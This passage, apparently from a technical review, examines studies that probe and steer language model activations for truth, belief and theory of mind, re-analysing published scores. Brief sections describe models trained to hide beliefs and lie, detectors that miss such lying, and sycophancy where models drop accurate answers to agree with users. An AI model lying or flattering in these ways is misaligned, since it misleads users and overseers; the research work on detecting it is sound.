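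They also compared three kinds of further training. The first used 300 in-character answers per persona. The second, Open Character Training, used a written outline of the character's outlook and the model's self-descriptions in character. The third produced emergent misalignment, where narrow training on bad behaviour makes a model behave badly much more widely. For that model, the researchers used other statements, including denials of historical atrocities.

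| Training | Rise in probe score | Stands by the claim when challenged | Reasons from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-character answers | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The character-trained model maintained its false claims at least as often as the misaligned model, but its probe scores rose less than half as much. How often a model maintains its claims is therefore a poor predictor of its truth-probe scores.

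The probe also responded to the characters. Under prompting, it gave higher scores to falsehoods that the character would have accepted than to falsehoods on the same topics that the character would have rejected, for all 15 characters. The accepted falsehoods scored 0.43 after training on in-character answers, so they must have started near 0.38, well above the average for false statements. This suggests that the probe partly detects how plausible a claim is or how often people have made it. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that it may track coherence or likelihood.

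A language model can play anyone, so its own view has to be defined. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) defines a model's "default belief" as the answer that its ordinary assistant persona gives consistently when it has no incentive to lie. The researchers sample five answers to each question and discard questions on which the assistant is wrong. This filter suits a test of lie detectors, but the model's belief then matches the truth on every remaining question, so the results can't distinguish a probe that tracks the model's belief from one that tracks only the facts.

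Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, instead trained 13 reasoning models to hold a hidden belief and say the opposite, and verified the beliefs in the models' written reasoning. In tests on 31 open models that were prompted to lie, lie detectors that use activations had worked better on more capable models. The detectors performed much worse on the 13 trained models.

### The search for a truth direction

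The idea that a model might mark sentences as true or false along one direction in its activations is slightly older than the belief probes. In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues looked for such a direction without using any truth labels. They took pairs of opposite statements, x⁺ ("The earth is flat") and x⁻ ("The earth is not flat"), and fitted a probe p to minimise

loss = average of [1 − p(x⁺) − p(x⁻)]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

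The squared bracket is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for opposite statements. The other term stops the probe from giving every statement a probability of 0.5. The probes were often more than 80% accurate, slightly better than the models' own answers. Accuracy was 62% on GPT-J, the only model in the study with the decoder-only design that chatbots now use.

In 2023, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark took statements labelled true or false and subtracted the model's average activation for the false ones from its average for the true ones. The resulting direction also separated true from false statements on new topics, and moving a statement's activations along it tended to change the model's verdict on that statement.

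In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested Burns and colleagues' method and a supervised method by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell on LLaMA-30B. The supervised probes classified scientific facts with 81–83% accuracy. On negated versions of the facts, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to 37–41%. Adding the original facts and some negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts to only 53–60%.

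Burns and colleagues' method was effectively no better than chance, with accuracies of 50% to 57%. At the last layer, the probe gave statements without "not" an average probability of 0.968 and statements with "not" an average of 0.035, so it had only detected the word "not". A pair with exactly those values still has a loss of about 0.001, which is close to perfect.

Their deeper objection is that many properties coincide with truth on any dataset that researchers can label with confidence. Their examples include "true and commonly believed" and "believed by person X". Burns and colleagues' consistency condition cannot exclude such properties, because for any statement x,

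Pr(x is true and commonly believed) + Pr(x is false or not commonly believed) = 1

BigToM rules out one alternative on this list, because the oracle and protagonist labels differ whenever Noor misses the swap. But the oracle label could equally well describe what the narrator says, what an attentive reader would conclude, or what the model believes. A story with an unreliable narrator would begin to separate these three interpretations.

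Levinstein and Herrmann also describe a forecaster whose uncle is always wrong about share prices. The forecaster can make accurate predictions by reversing the uncle's advice, but the uncle neither believes these predictions nor acts on them. A probe could extract accurate verdicts from a model in the same way.

Later studies found that truth directions exist but are less universal than they first seemed. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on simple facts at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In layers 4 to 10, the probes almost always ranked false negated statements above true ones, while in the middle layers they ranked them well. But depth cannot fully explain the failures in LLaMA-30B, because those occurred in its last nine layers. Poulis and colleagues also found that directions for arithmetic emerge in later layers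 than those for simple facts, and that probes generalise much less well when checking a statement takes several steps.

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) gives one reason a model might develop a truth direction. True statements tend to occur near other true statements, and false statements near other false ones, so tracking truth helps the model predict the next words. The researchers reproduced the emergence of such a direction in a one-layer toy model. On this account, a truth direction could begin as a record of what kind of text the model is processing, which need not be anyone's belief.

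### Four conditions for a belief

In a later paper, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), the same two philosophers, Herrmann and Levinstein, propose four conditions for a representation to count as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree.

The accuracy condition requires the decoded beliefs to be mostly right where the model should know the answer. The oracle probe easily meets this condition, apart from the doubts about surface cues. The condition needs rewording for the protagonist probe. When Noor misses the swap, a good protagonist probe outputs "true" for "The pitcher contains oat milk", which is false in the story, so it cannot be decoding the model's belief about the milk. At most, it decodes the model's belief about what Noor believes. Judged that way, it is much more accurate in the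 largest Llama-2 chat model than in Mistral-7B.

A coherent representation assigns the same truth value to "The pitcher contains almond milk" and "Almond milk is in the pitcher", the opposite value when "not" is added, and consistent values to combinations of sentences. BigToM's opposing statements name two different milks and do not negate each other, so success on them is little evidence of coherence. Bortoletto and colleagues came closest to testing coherence when they found that adding "in the end" generally lowered protagonist accuracy but left oracle accuracy high. The oracle probe seems more coherent by this measure, but neither probe has been properly tested.

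Uniformity requires one decoding rule to work across topics. In Mistral, heads with accurate probes on BigToM tended to have accurate probes on ToMi. This shows that the same heads are informative on both datasets, but the same probe weights might not work for both. A stricter test would apply an oracle probe, unchanged, to statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". Ying and colleagues successfully transferred probes between fiction and fact, which gives some reason to think the oracle probe would transfer too. However, Poulis and colleagues' results give a reason for doubt, because working out what is in the pitcher takes more than recalling a fact.

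Use requires the model to rely on the representation as a believer relies on a belief, beyond giving a verdict on one sentence. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine editing a model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry". If the representation functions as a belief, the edited model might recommend a newspaper to someone about to go out in the rain. For the oracle probe, an edit should change the model's answer about the milk and also, say, its answer about whether a customer with a nut allergy can safely drink the coffee. For the protagonist probe, an edit should change the model's answers about both what Noor thinks and what she does next.

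Decoding cannot establish any of this. When Ying and colleagues steered Llama along a direction that decodes truth in every domain, its answers became slightly worse, while steering along directions specific to one domain increased its confidence in correct answers. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) treats reality as one of the frames a model can select when it answers, and takes no position on whether anything in its account meets the four conditions.

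There is a good case for a more permissive standard. Decision theorists often derive a person's beliefs from her preferences, without requiring any particular representation in her head. Herrmann and Levinstein call uniformity a pragmatic requirement, and accept that a model that tracked truth differently in different domains would still have beliefs in some sense. The domain-specific directions in Llama had the more useful effects, so strictly requiring uniformity might exclude the representations that matter most.

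For theory of mind, the model's representation of Noor's belief does not have to be a belief. The philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposes three weaker conditions for a representation: it carries information about something, the model uses that information, and it can be wrong. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, distinguish the vehicle of a representation, such as a direction in the activations, from its content. The protagonist probe's direction could be a vehicle with the content "Noor thinks it is oat milk", even if the model believes nothing. Zhu and colleagues' claim about "self" does need the stricter standard for belief.

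### The model's view and the user's

Conversations are a better test than stories because a model and its user can both have a view on the same real question. The two views conflict in cases of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. In sycophancy research, "self" usually means the answer the model gives before anyone offers an opinion.

Ying and colleagues asked models science and mathematics questions, first without context and then with an invented user biography, such as that of a mathematics PhD who believes the answer is (A). They paired cases in which the model switched to the user's answer with cases in which it kept its own. Probes trained on this contrast detected switching almost perfectly, but probes trained on ordinary truth did poorly. The truth probes' AUROC, the chance of ranking a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5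 for guessing), was 0.62 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama chat model and 0.74 for its base version. Chat training seems to make the model represent sycophantic answers less like other falsehoods. But the probes trained on switching detect whether the model adopted the user's answer, not what the user believes or what the model still believes.

A model that gives way to the user's opinion might not be overriding a belief. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) reports that the user's opinion reaches the final position of the prompt several layers before the model retrieves an answer, and then biases the retrieval. If so, the model may never form the answer it would otherwise have given. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) studies models that retract a correct answer after the user objects, and finds that the attention heads involved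 attend to the objection.

*Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) uses probes to predict how strongly, not just whether, a reasoning model leans towards the user's suggestion at each step. The researchers also trained classifiers on the text alone. The activation probes outperformed these classifiers by 15.2% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but did worse by 8.7% for Falcon-H1R. In Falcon, the activations may therefore add no information beyond the text.

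Other probes decode what a model assumes about its user. *Social Priors* (2026) reports that Myra Cheng and colleagues found that a model's stated assumptions, such as that the user wants emotional support, predict how sycophantic its reply will be (a correlation of 0.62). Steering with probes for these assumptions changed the sycophancy. When *Social Priors* compared stated assumptions with replies to 300 requests for advice, the correlation was only 0.31 in the original model and vanished in one of four altered versions. These probes do not separate the user's view from the model's, because wanting support is not a belief about the question under discussion.

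A user's opinion is also evidence, so a sensible model might update on it without being sycophantic. *BASIL* (2025) controls for this by measuring how far the model's stated probability moves when a third party holds the opinion, and how much further it moves when the user holds it. *BASIL* compares only the model's outputs, not its activations, but the internal studies could use the same control.

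"Self" has a more natural meaning when the model acts for itself. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) trains probes to predict an agent's position on a grid, whether it has a key, and the status of a door. It never puts the same state in both the training and test data, which avoids the problem of memorised statements in the BigToM probes. However, its probes cover the agent's own situation, not what another agent believes about it.

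In their work on self-other overlap, Marc Carauleanu and colleagues fine-tune a model so that its activations for text about itself resemble those for text about someone else. They aim to reduce deception, and they check whether the model can still take another's perspective. The check matters because a model that merged self and other completely could not keep its own answer apart from Noor's. Passing it would not show where the model keeps them apart, however, since the distinction might survive in activations that the training did not target.

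None of these experiments decodes both the model's own belief and another agent's in one non-fictional setting, and there may be no published experiment that does. Ying and colleagues' multiple-choice questions would be a good starting point. Researchers could select the ones that a model consistently gets wrong and add a user who prefers a different wrong answer, so that the truth, the model's view and the user's view are three different options. They could then train a separate probe for each, and replace the user with a third party as a control. This could show whether the activations represent the model's own belief as well as the truth and the opinions stated in the prompt.

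## Editing attention heads along probe directions

Zhu and colleagues tested whether the models' answers depend on what the probes had decoded. They shifted the models' activations along the probes' directions and asked the BigToM questions again. Kenneth Li's group introduced this method, called inference-time intervention, in 2023 and used it to make a language model answer more truthfully.

### A fixed push to sixteen heads

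The researchers rank the attention heads by probe accuracy on validation items and keep the best K. For each of these heads they take a direction θ from a probe's weights and measure σ, the standard deviation of the head's activations along that direction. Then, at every token the model generates, they add α × σ × θ to the head's output, where α sets the strength of the push. For layer l, with the sum running over the heads h, the computation becomes

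x_(l+1) = x_l + Σ Q_h [Att_h(P_h x_l) + α σ_h θ_h]

Here x_l is the residual stream. The head's usual steps are P_h, which projects the stream down into the head's space, Att_h, which gathers information across tokens, and Q_h, which projects the result back. Heads outside the top K get no added term. Zhu and colleagues tried many combinations of K and α and chose to edit 16 of Mistral's 1,024 heads.

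Q_h is a linear operation, so the edit can be separated from the rest of the layer:

x_(l+1) = [x_l + Σ Q_h Att_h(P_h x_l)] + α Σ σ_h Q_h θ_h

The expression in brackets is the layer's ordinary computation. The last term is a constant, so it adds no information about whether Noor sees the swap. If the edited model gets better at distinguishing the two versions, it must be using information it already had.

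Zhu and colleagues compared four kinds of direction:

- random directions;
- the protagonist direction, towards "true for Noor";
- the reversed oracle direction, away from "true in the story";
- the joint direction, towards the joint probe's class "true for Noor but false in the story".

All the directions except the random ones come from probe weights. The contrastive steering in the next section instead uses differences between activations for right and wrong answers.

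### Forward-belief scores before and after

The test set has 100 stories, so each percentage point below is one story. The last two columns are calculated from the published scores. "Neither right" includes answers the grader could not read.

| Model | Edit | True belief | False belief | Both right | Exactly one right | Neither right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | None | 95% | 33% | 31% | 66% | 3% |
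| Mistral-7B | Random | 97% | 33% | 32% | 66% | 2% |
| Mistral-7B | Protagonist | 96% | 30% | 29% | 68% | 3% |
| Mistral-7B | Reversed oracle | 84% | 49% | 41% | 51% | 8% |
| Mistral-7B | Joint | 85% | 66% | 58% | 35% | 7% |
| DeepSeek-7B | None | 73% | 47% | 37% | 46% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-7B | Random | 72% | 49% | 40% | 41% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-7B | Protagonist | 73% | 50% | 42% | 39% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-7B | Reversed oracle | 65% | 46% | 44% | 23% | 33% |
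| DeepSeek-7B | Joint | 63% | 74% | 38% | 61% | 1% |

Random directions changed no published score here by more than three points. The protagonist direction had little more effect, which Zhu and colleagues tentatively attribute to a stronger oracle signal that overpowers it. A simpler possibility is that the probe learned to judge one finished statement, but a model answering a question has to choose between two. A push towards "Noor believes this" could favour either. "Noor believes this although it is false" fits only the milk's original state, so the joint direction can favour that answer, which is wrong in the true-belief version.

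The joint direction had by far the largest effect on Mistral. It doubled the false-belief score and lowered the true-belief score by ten points, and the share of stories with exactly one version right fell from 66% to 35%. DeepSeek's false-belief score rose almost as much, from 47% to 74%, but it got both versions right on only one more story than before. Its share with exactly one right rose from 46% to 61%, so the edit seems to have mainly shifted DeepSeek towards one answer.

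### What the edited models wrote

Zhu and colleagues list every forward-belief answer whose correctness the joint edit changed. For DeepSeek there are 59, and 56 of them switched from option b) to option a). Of the 59, 48 switched to the option describing the original state of affairs, such as unspoiled mangoes or a full beehive. The edit therefore affected which letter DeepSeek chose at least as much as which belief it chose.

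The order of the options can greatly inflate the paired score of a model that favors one letter. The printed answers include both versions of 16 stories, and in all 16 the right answer has the same letter in both versions. For example, when Aiko the florist doesn't notice that her flowers have wilted, option a) is that she believes they are fresh, and when she does notice, option a) is that she believes they have wilted. If the other stories follow this pattern, a model that always picks a) would get both versions right in about half the stories and both wrong in the rest. Its paired score would be around 50% without using the story at all, compared with 25% for random guessing.

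One way to correct for this is to subtract the share with neither version right:

both right − neither right = T + F − 1

T and F are the true-belief and false-belief scores. The difference is zero on average for a model that guesses at random, one that always reports reality, and one that always picks the same letter, provided each letter is right equally often. Reversing the oracle direction gave DeepSeek its best paired score, 44%, but made it worse by this measure, lowering the difference from 20 points to 11.

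The joint direction raised the corrected figure from 28 points to 51 for Mistral and from 20 to 37 for DeepSeek. DeepSeek's result is therefore better than its paired score suggests, although some of the gain is unrelated to beliefs. Before the edit, DeepSeek got both versions of 17 stories wrong, and the corrections show that it had nearly always chosen b) both times. After the edit, only one such story remained. Removing a preference for b) would improve its answers in these stories even if the edit didn't change how it represents the characters.

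Mistral's corrected answers show no such shift, since 18 of the 33 moved to a) and 15 to b). However, in 13 of them, Mistral had already written the right belief before the edit, but under the wrong letter. In one story, an underwater eruption scatters the fish without Takeshi noticing. Mistral chose the letter for an empty ocean, then wrote that Takeshi believes the ocean is teeming with fish. In three more answers, it chose the wrong letter but wrote that the character did not know about the change. In the remaining 17 stories, the edit clearly reversed Mistral's account of what the character thought.

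Ten of Mistral's true-belief answers went from being marked correct to being marked wrong after the edit, but three of them gave the right letter in a format that the grader did not recognise. Counting those three as correct would raise the true-belief score after the edit from 85% to 88%.

Six of the other seven state the original situation, and a few add a remark about time, such as "initially". About ten of the 33 corrected false-belief answers contain similar remarks, such as "before the power outage" and "at the start of". Before the edit, Mistral's remarks were more often about reality, such as that the canvas "is actually ruined". Editing along the joint direction may therefore move the answer back to an earlier moment in the story, which in a false-belief story gives the same answer as taking the character's point of view.

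### How a constant push can raise the paired score

Suppose Mistral's final layers compute a score for almond milk, the milk that is really in the pitcher. The model answers "almond" when the score is positive and "oat" when it is negative. If the score is 3 when Noor sees the swap and 1 when she does not, Mistral answers "almond" both times and gets the false-belief version wrong, even though the two scores differ. An edit that subtracts 2 from both scores makes them 1 and −1, so both answers are right, but the gap between the scores is still 2.

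Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate sensitivity from bias, gives a rough estimate of how much a shift like this could explain. It assumes that the leans in the two versions follow bell curves of equal width. Mistral's original scores of 95% and 33% then put the two averages about 1.2 standard deviations apart. A constant shift that raised the false-belief score to 66% would lower the true-belief score to about 79%. The edited model scored 85%, and chance could easily account for the six-story difference. A change in bias is therefore enough to explain most of the improvement, although answers with mismatched letters make the estimate less reliable. The same calculation for DeepSeek predicts a true-belief score of 46%, far below the actual 63%, probably because the edit also changed the model's preference between letters.

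The effect of varying α, the strength of the edit, fits this account. As Zhu and colleagues increased α on Mistral, accuracy rose consistently on false-belief stories and fell slightly on true-belief stories, partly because more answers became invalid. In one example they plot, increasing α shifts the next-token probabilities until the model's choice reverses.

They do not say whether they chose K and α on stories outside the test set. If they used the test stories, the 58% paired score would be somewhat inflated. The comparison with random directions is also flawed, because the push is α times the standard deviation along each direction, so the same α can give a larger push along one direction than another. Random vectors of the same length as the joint edit would be a fairer control.

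### Other questions and other stories

Zhu and colleagues fitted separate probes for forward-action and backward-belief questions and edited the model along those probes' joint directions. They also tried the unchanged forward-belief direction on these questions, an approach labelled "transferred" here.

| Model and question | Edit | True belief | False belief | Both right | Exactly one right | Neither right |
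|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, forward action | None | 92% | 30% | 26% | 70% | 4% |
| | Own direction | 88% | 41% | 31% | 67% | 2% |
| | Transferred | 90% | 40% | 33% | 64% | 3% |
| Mistral, backward belief | None | 91% | 22% | 16% | 81% | 3% |
| | Own direction | 61% | 44% | 41% | 23% | 36% |
| | Transferred | 73% | 38% | 22% | 67% | 11% |
| DeepSeek, forward action | None | 77% | 48% | 31% | 63% | 6% |
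| | Own direction | 75% | 60% | 39% | 57% | 4% |
| | Transferred | 75% | 57% | 37% | 58% | 5% |
| DeepSeek, backward belief | None | 64% | 50% | 29% | 56% | 15% |
| | Own direction | 54% | 66% | 31% | 58% | 11% |
| | Transferred | 57% | 57% | 28% | 58% | 14% |

After editing, Mistral gave fewer right answers on backward belief, even though its paired score rose from 16% to 41%, apparently one of the best results in the study. Its true-belief score fell by 30 points, while its false-belief score rose by only 22. The share of stories in which it got neither version right rose from 3% to 36%. The edited model may have failed to answer in the required format in many stories, or started to favour one letter. The printed answers cover only forward belief, so they don't show which happened.

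The results are clearer on forward action, where both directions improved both models' paired scores by 5 to 8 points without increasing the share with neither right. The transferred direction did about as well as the one fitted to the task. It did not have the same success on backward belief, where the corrected figure went from 13 points to 11 for Mistral and stayed at 14 for DeepSeek. Zhu and colleagues take the transfer as a sign that the directions may work as more universal belief representations. The results support this for the two forward tasks, but a direction that just pushed the model towards the original situation in general would also transfer between them.

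Zhu and colleagues explain why the directions generalise using the gradients described earlier, which measure how much a small change to each input token would alter the top heads' projection onto the joint direction. The words with the most influence matter for all three question types. But the gradients measure only how the story affects the activations, so testing how the activations affect the answer requires an edit.

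Zhu and colleagues also applied the BigToM heads and directions to ToMi. Mistral's accuracy on false-belief questions rose from 63.8% to 71.0%, while random directions left it at 63.3%. Its overall accuracy rose only from 66.0% to 67.9%. If false-belief questions make up more than about 26% of the test, accuracy on the rest must have fallen. The direction clearly affects answers outside BigToM's style of story, but it may make some of the other answers less accurate.

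The edit does not seem to damage Mistral's general abilities. Its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, went from 57.5% to 57.7%, and its scores on three tests of grammar, paraphrase and inference changed by about one point or less. Zhu and colleagues did not report these checks for DeepSeek, the model whose preference between letters shifted.

### Moving agents in a grid world

*From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to models that process video as well as text. Its dataset, GridToM, has 1,296 short videos with captions. Each video shows two agents, drawn as triangles, on a map of three coloured rooms. In one example, the yellow agent watches the white agent enter the red room, then goes into the green room. If yellow leaves its door open, it sees white move to the purple room. If yellow closes the door, it misses the move and should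 still believe that white is in the red room. A second-order question asks what white thinks yellow believes.

On these stories, some strong models made the opposite error to Mistral's. Given video and text, GPT-4o answered every first-order false-belief question correctly but only 6.2% of the true-belief ones, as if the character had never seen the move. Twelve human participants scored about 99.9% on both versions.

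Li and colleagues edited two open models with about 7 billion parameters, LLaVA-NeXT-Video and Qwen2-VL, using 148 samples to fit and validate the probes and 500 to test the models. In these results, each cell gives the score before and after the edit, and the last column is again calculated:

| Model, input and question | True belief | False belief | Both right | Exactly one right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
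| LLaVA, video and text, first-order | 53.2 → 63.8% | 42.8 → 51.6% | 0.8 → 22.0% | 94.4 → 71.4% |
| LLaVA, video only, first-order | 50.8 → 54.4% | 48.2 → 51.2% | 0.4 → 16.4% | 98.2 → 72.8% |
| Qwen2-VL, video only, first-order | 52.2 → 53.8% | 48.6 → 52.2% | 5.2 → 18.6% | 90.4 → 68.8% |
| LLaVA, video and text, second-order | 48.7 → 61.1% | 39.8 → 42.2% | 0.2 → 10.2% | 88.1 → 82.9% |
| Qwen2-VL, video and text, second-order | 64.3 → 75.1% | 37.8 → 46.6% | 15.4 → 24.2% | 71.3 → 73.3% |

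Even after the edit, every paired score in the table is below the 25% that coin flips would give. Before the edit, LLaVA named the same room in both versions of nearly every first-order story, so its paired score was almost zero. Any disturbance that made its answers more random would have raised that score. Added randomness could explain most of the gains with video alone, where average accuracy stayed at 53% or less. It cannot fully explain LLaVA's first-order result with video and text, because average accuracy there rose from 48.0% to 57.7%. The results table does not include edits along random directions for comparison.

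The table leaves out Qwen2-VL's first-order result with video and text because the published scores contradict each other. After the edit, the model reportedly scores 60.4% on true-belief versions of the stories, 97.4% on false-belief versions and 31.2% on getting both versions right. But it must get both right for at least 57.8% of stories, because it gets the false-belief version wrong for only 2.6%. Li and colleagues report the true-belief gain as 33.8 points. The scores would be consistent if 33.8% were instead the true-belief score after the edit, which would make the gain 7.2 points.

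It is also unclear what the probes detect. For first-order false-belief stories, Li and colleagues used the full video as negative samples and video from the character's perspective, with everything behind the closed door masked, as positive samples. A probe can separate these by detecting the masking, without any information about belief, so the edited heads might respond to how much of the map is visible.

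Li and colleagues report that α works from roughly −50 to 50, and that varying K and α within the valid range changes performance by at most 10% on average. They take this as a sign that the method does not need careful tuning. But the gains for LLaVA with video and text are about 9 and 11 points, so variation of that size matters. An α of 50 would also push a head's activations by 50 standard deviations, far beyond anything a real video is likely to produce.

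*Video-Only ToM* (2026) adapts the method to multimodal models by adding together two directions, one for visual attention and one for reasoning about beliefs. It uses the same visual heads for every task but selects different reasoning heads for each. Testing the two directions separately would be useful, because better attention to the video could improve answers about beliefs without changing how the model reasons about them.

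### Are the decoded beliefs causally important?

Zhu and colleagues conclude that the belief representations have a "pivotal role" in social reasoning. Their project page claims only that manipulating these representations can significantly affect how well a model reasons about other minds. The Mistral results support this weaker claim, since the joint direction changed many answers and random directions changed few. The stronger claim holds only if the edit works by changing the represented belief, but an edit that pushed the model towards the original state or an earlier moment would produce much the same scores.

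*Agentic Large Language Models* (Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) cites Zhu and colleagues' edits as evidence that altering representations alters answers. The textbook also describes a more specific edit to a small model trained to predict moves in the board game Othello. Researchers decoded the board from the model's activations, edited the activations to flip a piece, and found that the model then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. An edit that only favoured certain moves would not have produced the right set of moves for each new position.

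A comparable edit to Noor's story would change the model's answers about her belief, in either direction, and about her next action, but not its answer about what is really in the pitcher. Zhu and colleagues did not ask their edited models about the real milk, though that test would be easy to run and informative. If the edit made Mistral answer that the pitcher really contains oat milk, the joint direction would be changing how the model represents the facts of the story as well as Noor's belief about them.

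## Steering with the difference between right and wrong answers

Zhu and colleagues took their steering directions from probes. Bortoletto and colleagues used contrastive activation addition instead, which needs no probes. Nina Rimsky's group had developed it to control behaviours such as refusal and sycophancy in Llama 2. The model processes a story p twice, once followed by a positive completion c⁺ and once by a negative completion c⁻. For each layer l, the researchers average the difference in activations over many stories:

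v_l = average of [a_l(p, c⁺) − a_l(p, c⁻)]

Here a_l is the residual stream at layer l. When the model answers a new question, the researchers multiply v_l by a strength α and add the result to a_l at every token after the prompt. For Llama-2-70B, this method requires 80 vectors, one per layer, while inference-time intervention requires 5,120 probes, one per attention head.

### Which completion counts as positive

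Bortoletto and colleagues explain the two completions only with a loose example. If the prompt is Noor's story, c⁺ "could be the true belief" and c⁻ the false one. "The true belief" might mean the statement Noor believes or the statement that matches the milk actually in the pitcher, and these two readings give very different vectors.

Suppose that naming almond milk instead of oat milk changes the activations by m, and that naming the milk Noor believes in, instead of the other one, changes them by c. When Noor sees the swap, the activations for "almond" minus those for "oat" are m + c. When she does not see it, the difference is m − c, because "oat" is now what she believes. If the positive completion is always what Noor believes, and both versions are equally common, then

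v = ½[(m + c) + (−m + c)] = c

If the positive completion is always what is really in the pitcher, then

v = ½[(m + c) + (m − c)] = m

Adding m would favour the real milk in every story, which should raise true-belief scores and lower false-belief scores. But one vector at one strength raised Llama-2-13B-chat's score from 84% to 97% on true-belief stories and from 56% to 94% on false-belief stories. The researchers therefore almost certainly used what Noor believes as the positive completion, which is also the right answer to the question. Chulo and Joshi (2026) apply the same method in *Decomposing Theory of Mind* and state that their positive completion is the correct answer.

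Any bias towards one milk cancels out in c. This is an advantage over the joint probe direction, which may simply have favoured the original state of affairs.

### The comparison with inference-time intervention

Bortoletto and colleagues steered the same twelve models they had probed. They used Zhu and colleagues' split of the stories, which leaves 100 for testing, and ranked the answers by the probability each model assigned them. They computed the vectors on forward belief only, then used them on all three question types. Llama-2-13B-chat improved most, with its paired score rising from 47% to 91% on forward belief and from 31% to 87% on backward belief. With inference-time intervention, it scored 59% and 48%.

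Bortoletto and colleagues conclude that contrastive addition outperforms inference-time intervention on every task, but the comparison may not be fair. Zhu and colleagues' large gains came from the joint direction, but Bortoletto and colleagues describe only two-class probes and do not say that they used the joint probe. They also seem to have tried many more settings for their own method, contrastive addition. Their results list three strengths for it, combined with layers from almost anywhere in the model, which gives up to 240 settings for Llama-2-70B, but only three strengths for inference-time intervention.

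### Models that always pick the same letter

Before steering, Llama-2-7B, Pythia-1B, Pythia-6.9B and Pythia-12B all score 44% on true-belief stories, 44% on false-belief stories and 44% on getting both right, on all three question types. Each model therefore gets both versions of 44 stories right and both versions of the other 56 wrong for each type.

The obvious explanation is that the models always pick the same letter. This fits the answers Zhu and colleagues printed, in which the right letter was the same for both versions of a story.

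Llama-2-7B-chat scores 55% or 56% on forward and backward belief. It seems to pick the same letter nearly every time, since always picking one letter would score 44% and the other 56%.

A switch from one letter to the other would therefore look like an improvement of 12 points. Inference-time intervention gave Pythia-70M, Pythia-1B and Pythia-12B a score of exactly 54% in all nine cells. Contrastive addition brought the paired scores of the four 44% models to between 54% and 56% on every task. Bortoletto and colleagues count these changes as gains, but the models could have made them without using the stories at all. (A complete switch should give 56%, so the order of the options may have differed slightly between runs.)

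### A separate setting for each score

Llama-2-7B also reached 66% on true-belief stories and 71% on false-belief stories of the forward-belief task, but with different steering settings. The true-belief score came from steering layer 11 at a strength of 2, the false-belief score from layer 31 at a strength of 1, and the paired score from layer 0. One setting might favour the real state of affairs and another the original state. Each would then raise one of the two scores, even if no single setting made the model better at telling true-belief stories from false-belief ones.

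Bortoletto and colleagues list a steering strength and a layer for every score. They do not say which data they used to choose these settings, but two of the listed strengths are zero, which means no steering. That makes sense only if they tried many settings, including no steering, and kept the best for each score. No score could then fall below its unsteered baseline, and none of the 108 does. Some of the asterisks for statistical significance are also hard to explain, because a gain of one story has an asterisk and a gain of 30 stories does not.

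The paired score is the safest to use because a single steered model must get both versions of a story right. It still needs the previous section's correction for letter preference, which subtracts the share of stories with neither version right. The corrected score equals T + F − 1, where T and F are the true-belief and false-belief scores. A model that always picks one letter gets −12 or +12 points on these stories. If the paired score at a given setting is B, T and F at that setting are each at least B, so the corrected score is at least 2B − 1. The bound is tighter when the reported T or F comes from the same setting. The table gives the results for the four largest Llama-2 models. No other model's paired score exceeds 61% on any task.

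| Model | Question type | Both right, unsteered | Both right, inference-time intervention | Both right, contrastive addition | Corrected figure, unsteered | Corrected figure, contrastive addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B | Forward belief | 35% | 35% | 66% | −4 | at least 51 |
| 13B | Forward action | 37% | 46% | 55% | 9 | at least 10 |
| 13B | Backward belief | 33% | 42% | 59% | −5 | at least 18 |
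| 13B-chat | Forward belief | 47% | 59% | 91% | 40 | 91 |
| 13B-chat | Forward action | 38% | 47% | 54% | 29 | at least 8 |
| 13B-chat | Backward belief | 31% | 48% | 87% | 20 | at least 81 |
| 70B | Forward belief | 78% | 78% | 95% | 77 | at least 90 |
| 70B | Forward action | 48% | 50% | 73% | 45 | at least 46 |
| 70B | Backward belief | 32% | 37% | 83% | 26 | at least 66 |
| 70B-chat | Forward belief | 56% | 59% | 89% | 44 | at least 81 |
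| 70B-chat | Forward action | 52% | 52% | 60% | 42 | at least 35 |
| 70B-chat | Backward belief | 52% | 54% | 80% | 22 | at least 68 |

Most of these gains on forward and backward belief are far too large to come from letter preference or a lucky choice of settings. The published scores do not establish a gain on forward action for any of the four models, but they do not rule one out.

Llama-2-13B-chat on forward belief is the only case with all three scores from one setting, so its results can be analyzed in more detail. Steering reduced the number of stories on which it got exactly one version right from 46 to 9, and the number on which it got neither right from 7 to 0. A shift in bias could explain most of Mistral's improvement under the joint edit, but it cannot explain this one. On the same bell-curve assumptions, the unsteered scores of 84% and 56% put the averages for the two versions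 about 1.1 standard deviations apart, and the best possible shift would bring both scores to about 72%. The steered scores of 97% and 94% imply a separation of about 3.4 standard deviations, so the steered model is much more sensitive to whether the character noticed the change.

### Noor's perspective or the right answer

In every pair used to compute the vector, the positive completion is both what the character believes and the right answer. The vector could therefore make the model take Noor's perspective, or make it better at picking the right option in this kind of question.

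The same vector is added for every story, so it cannot contain the answer to any particular one. It must change how later layers use what the model has already computed. Ravfogel and colleagues' account allows that a truth direction partly represents the kind of text the model is processing. If it does, a vector built from right answers might act as a signal that the answers in this text are reliable. The model would then rely more on its own interpretation of the story, whether or not the question was about anyone's beliefs.

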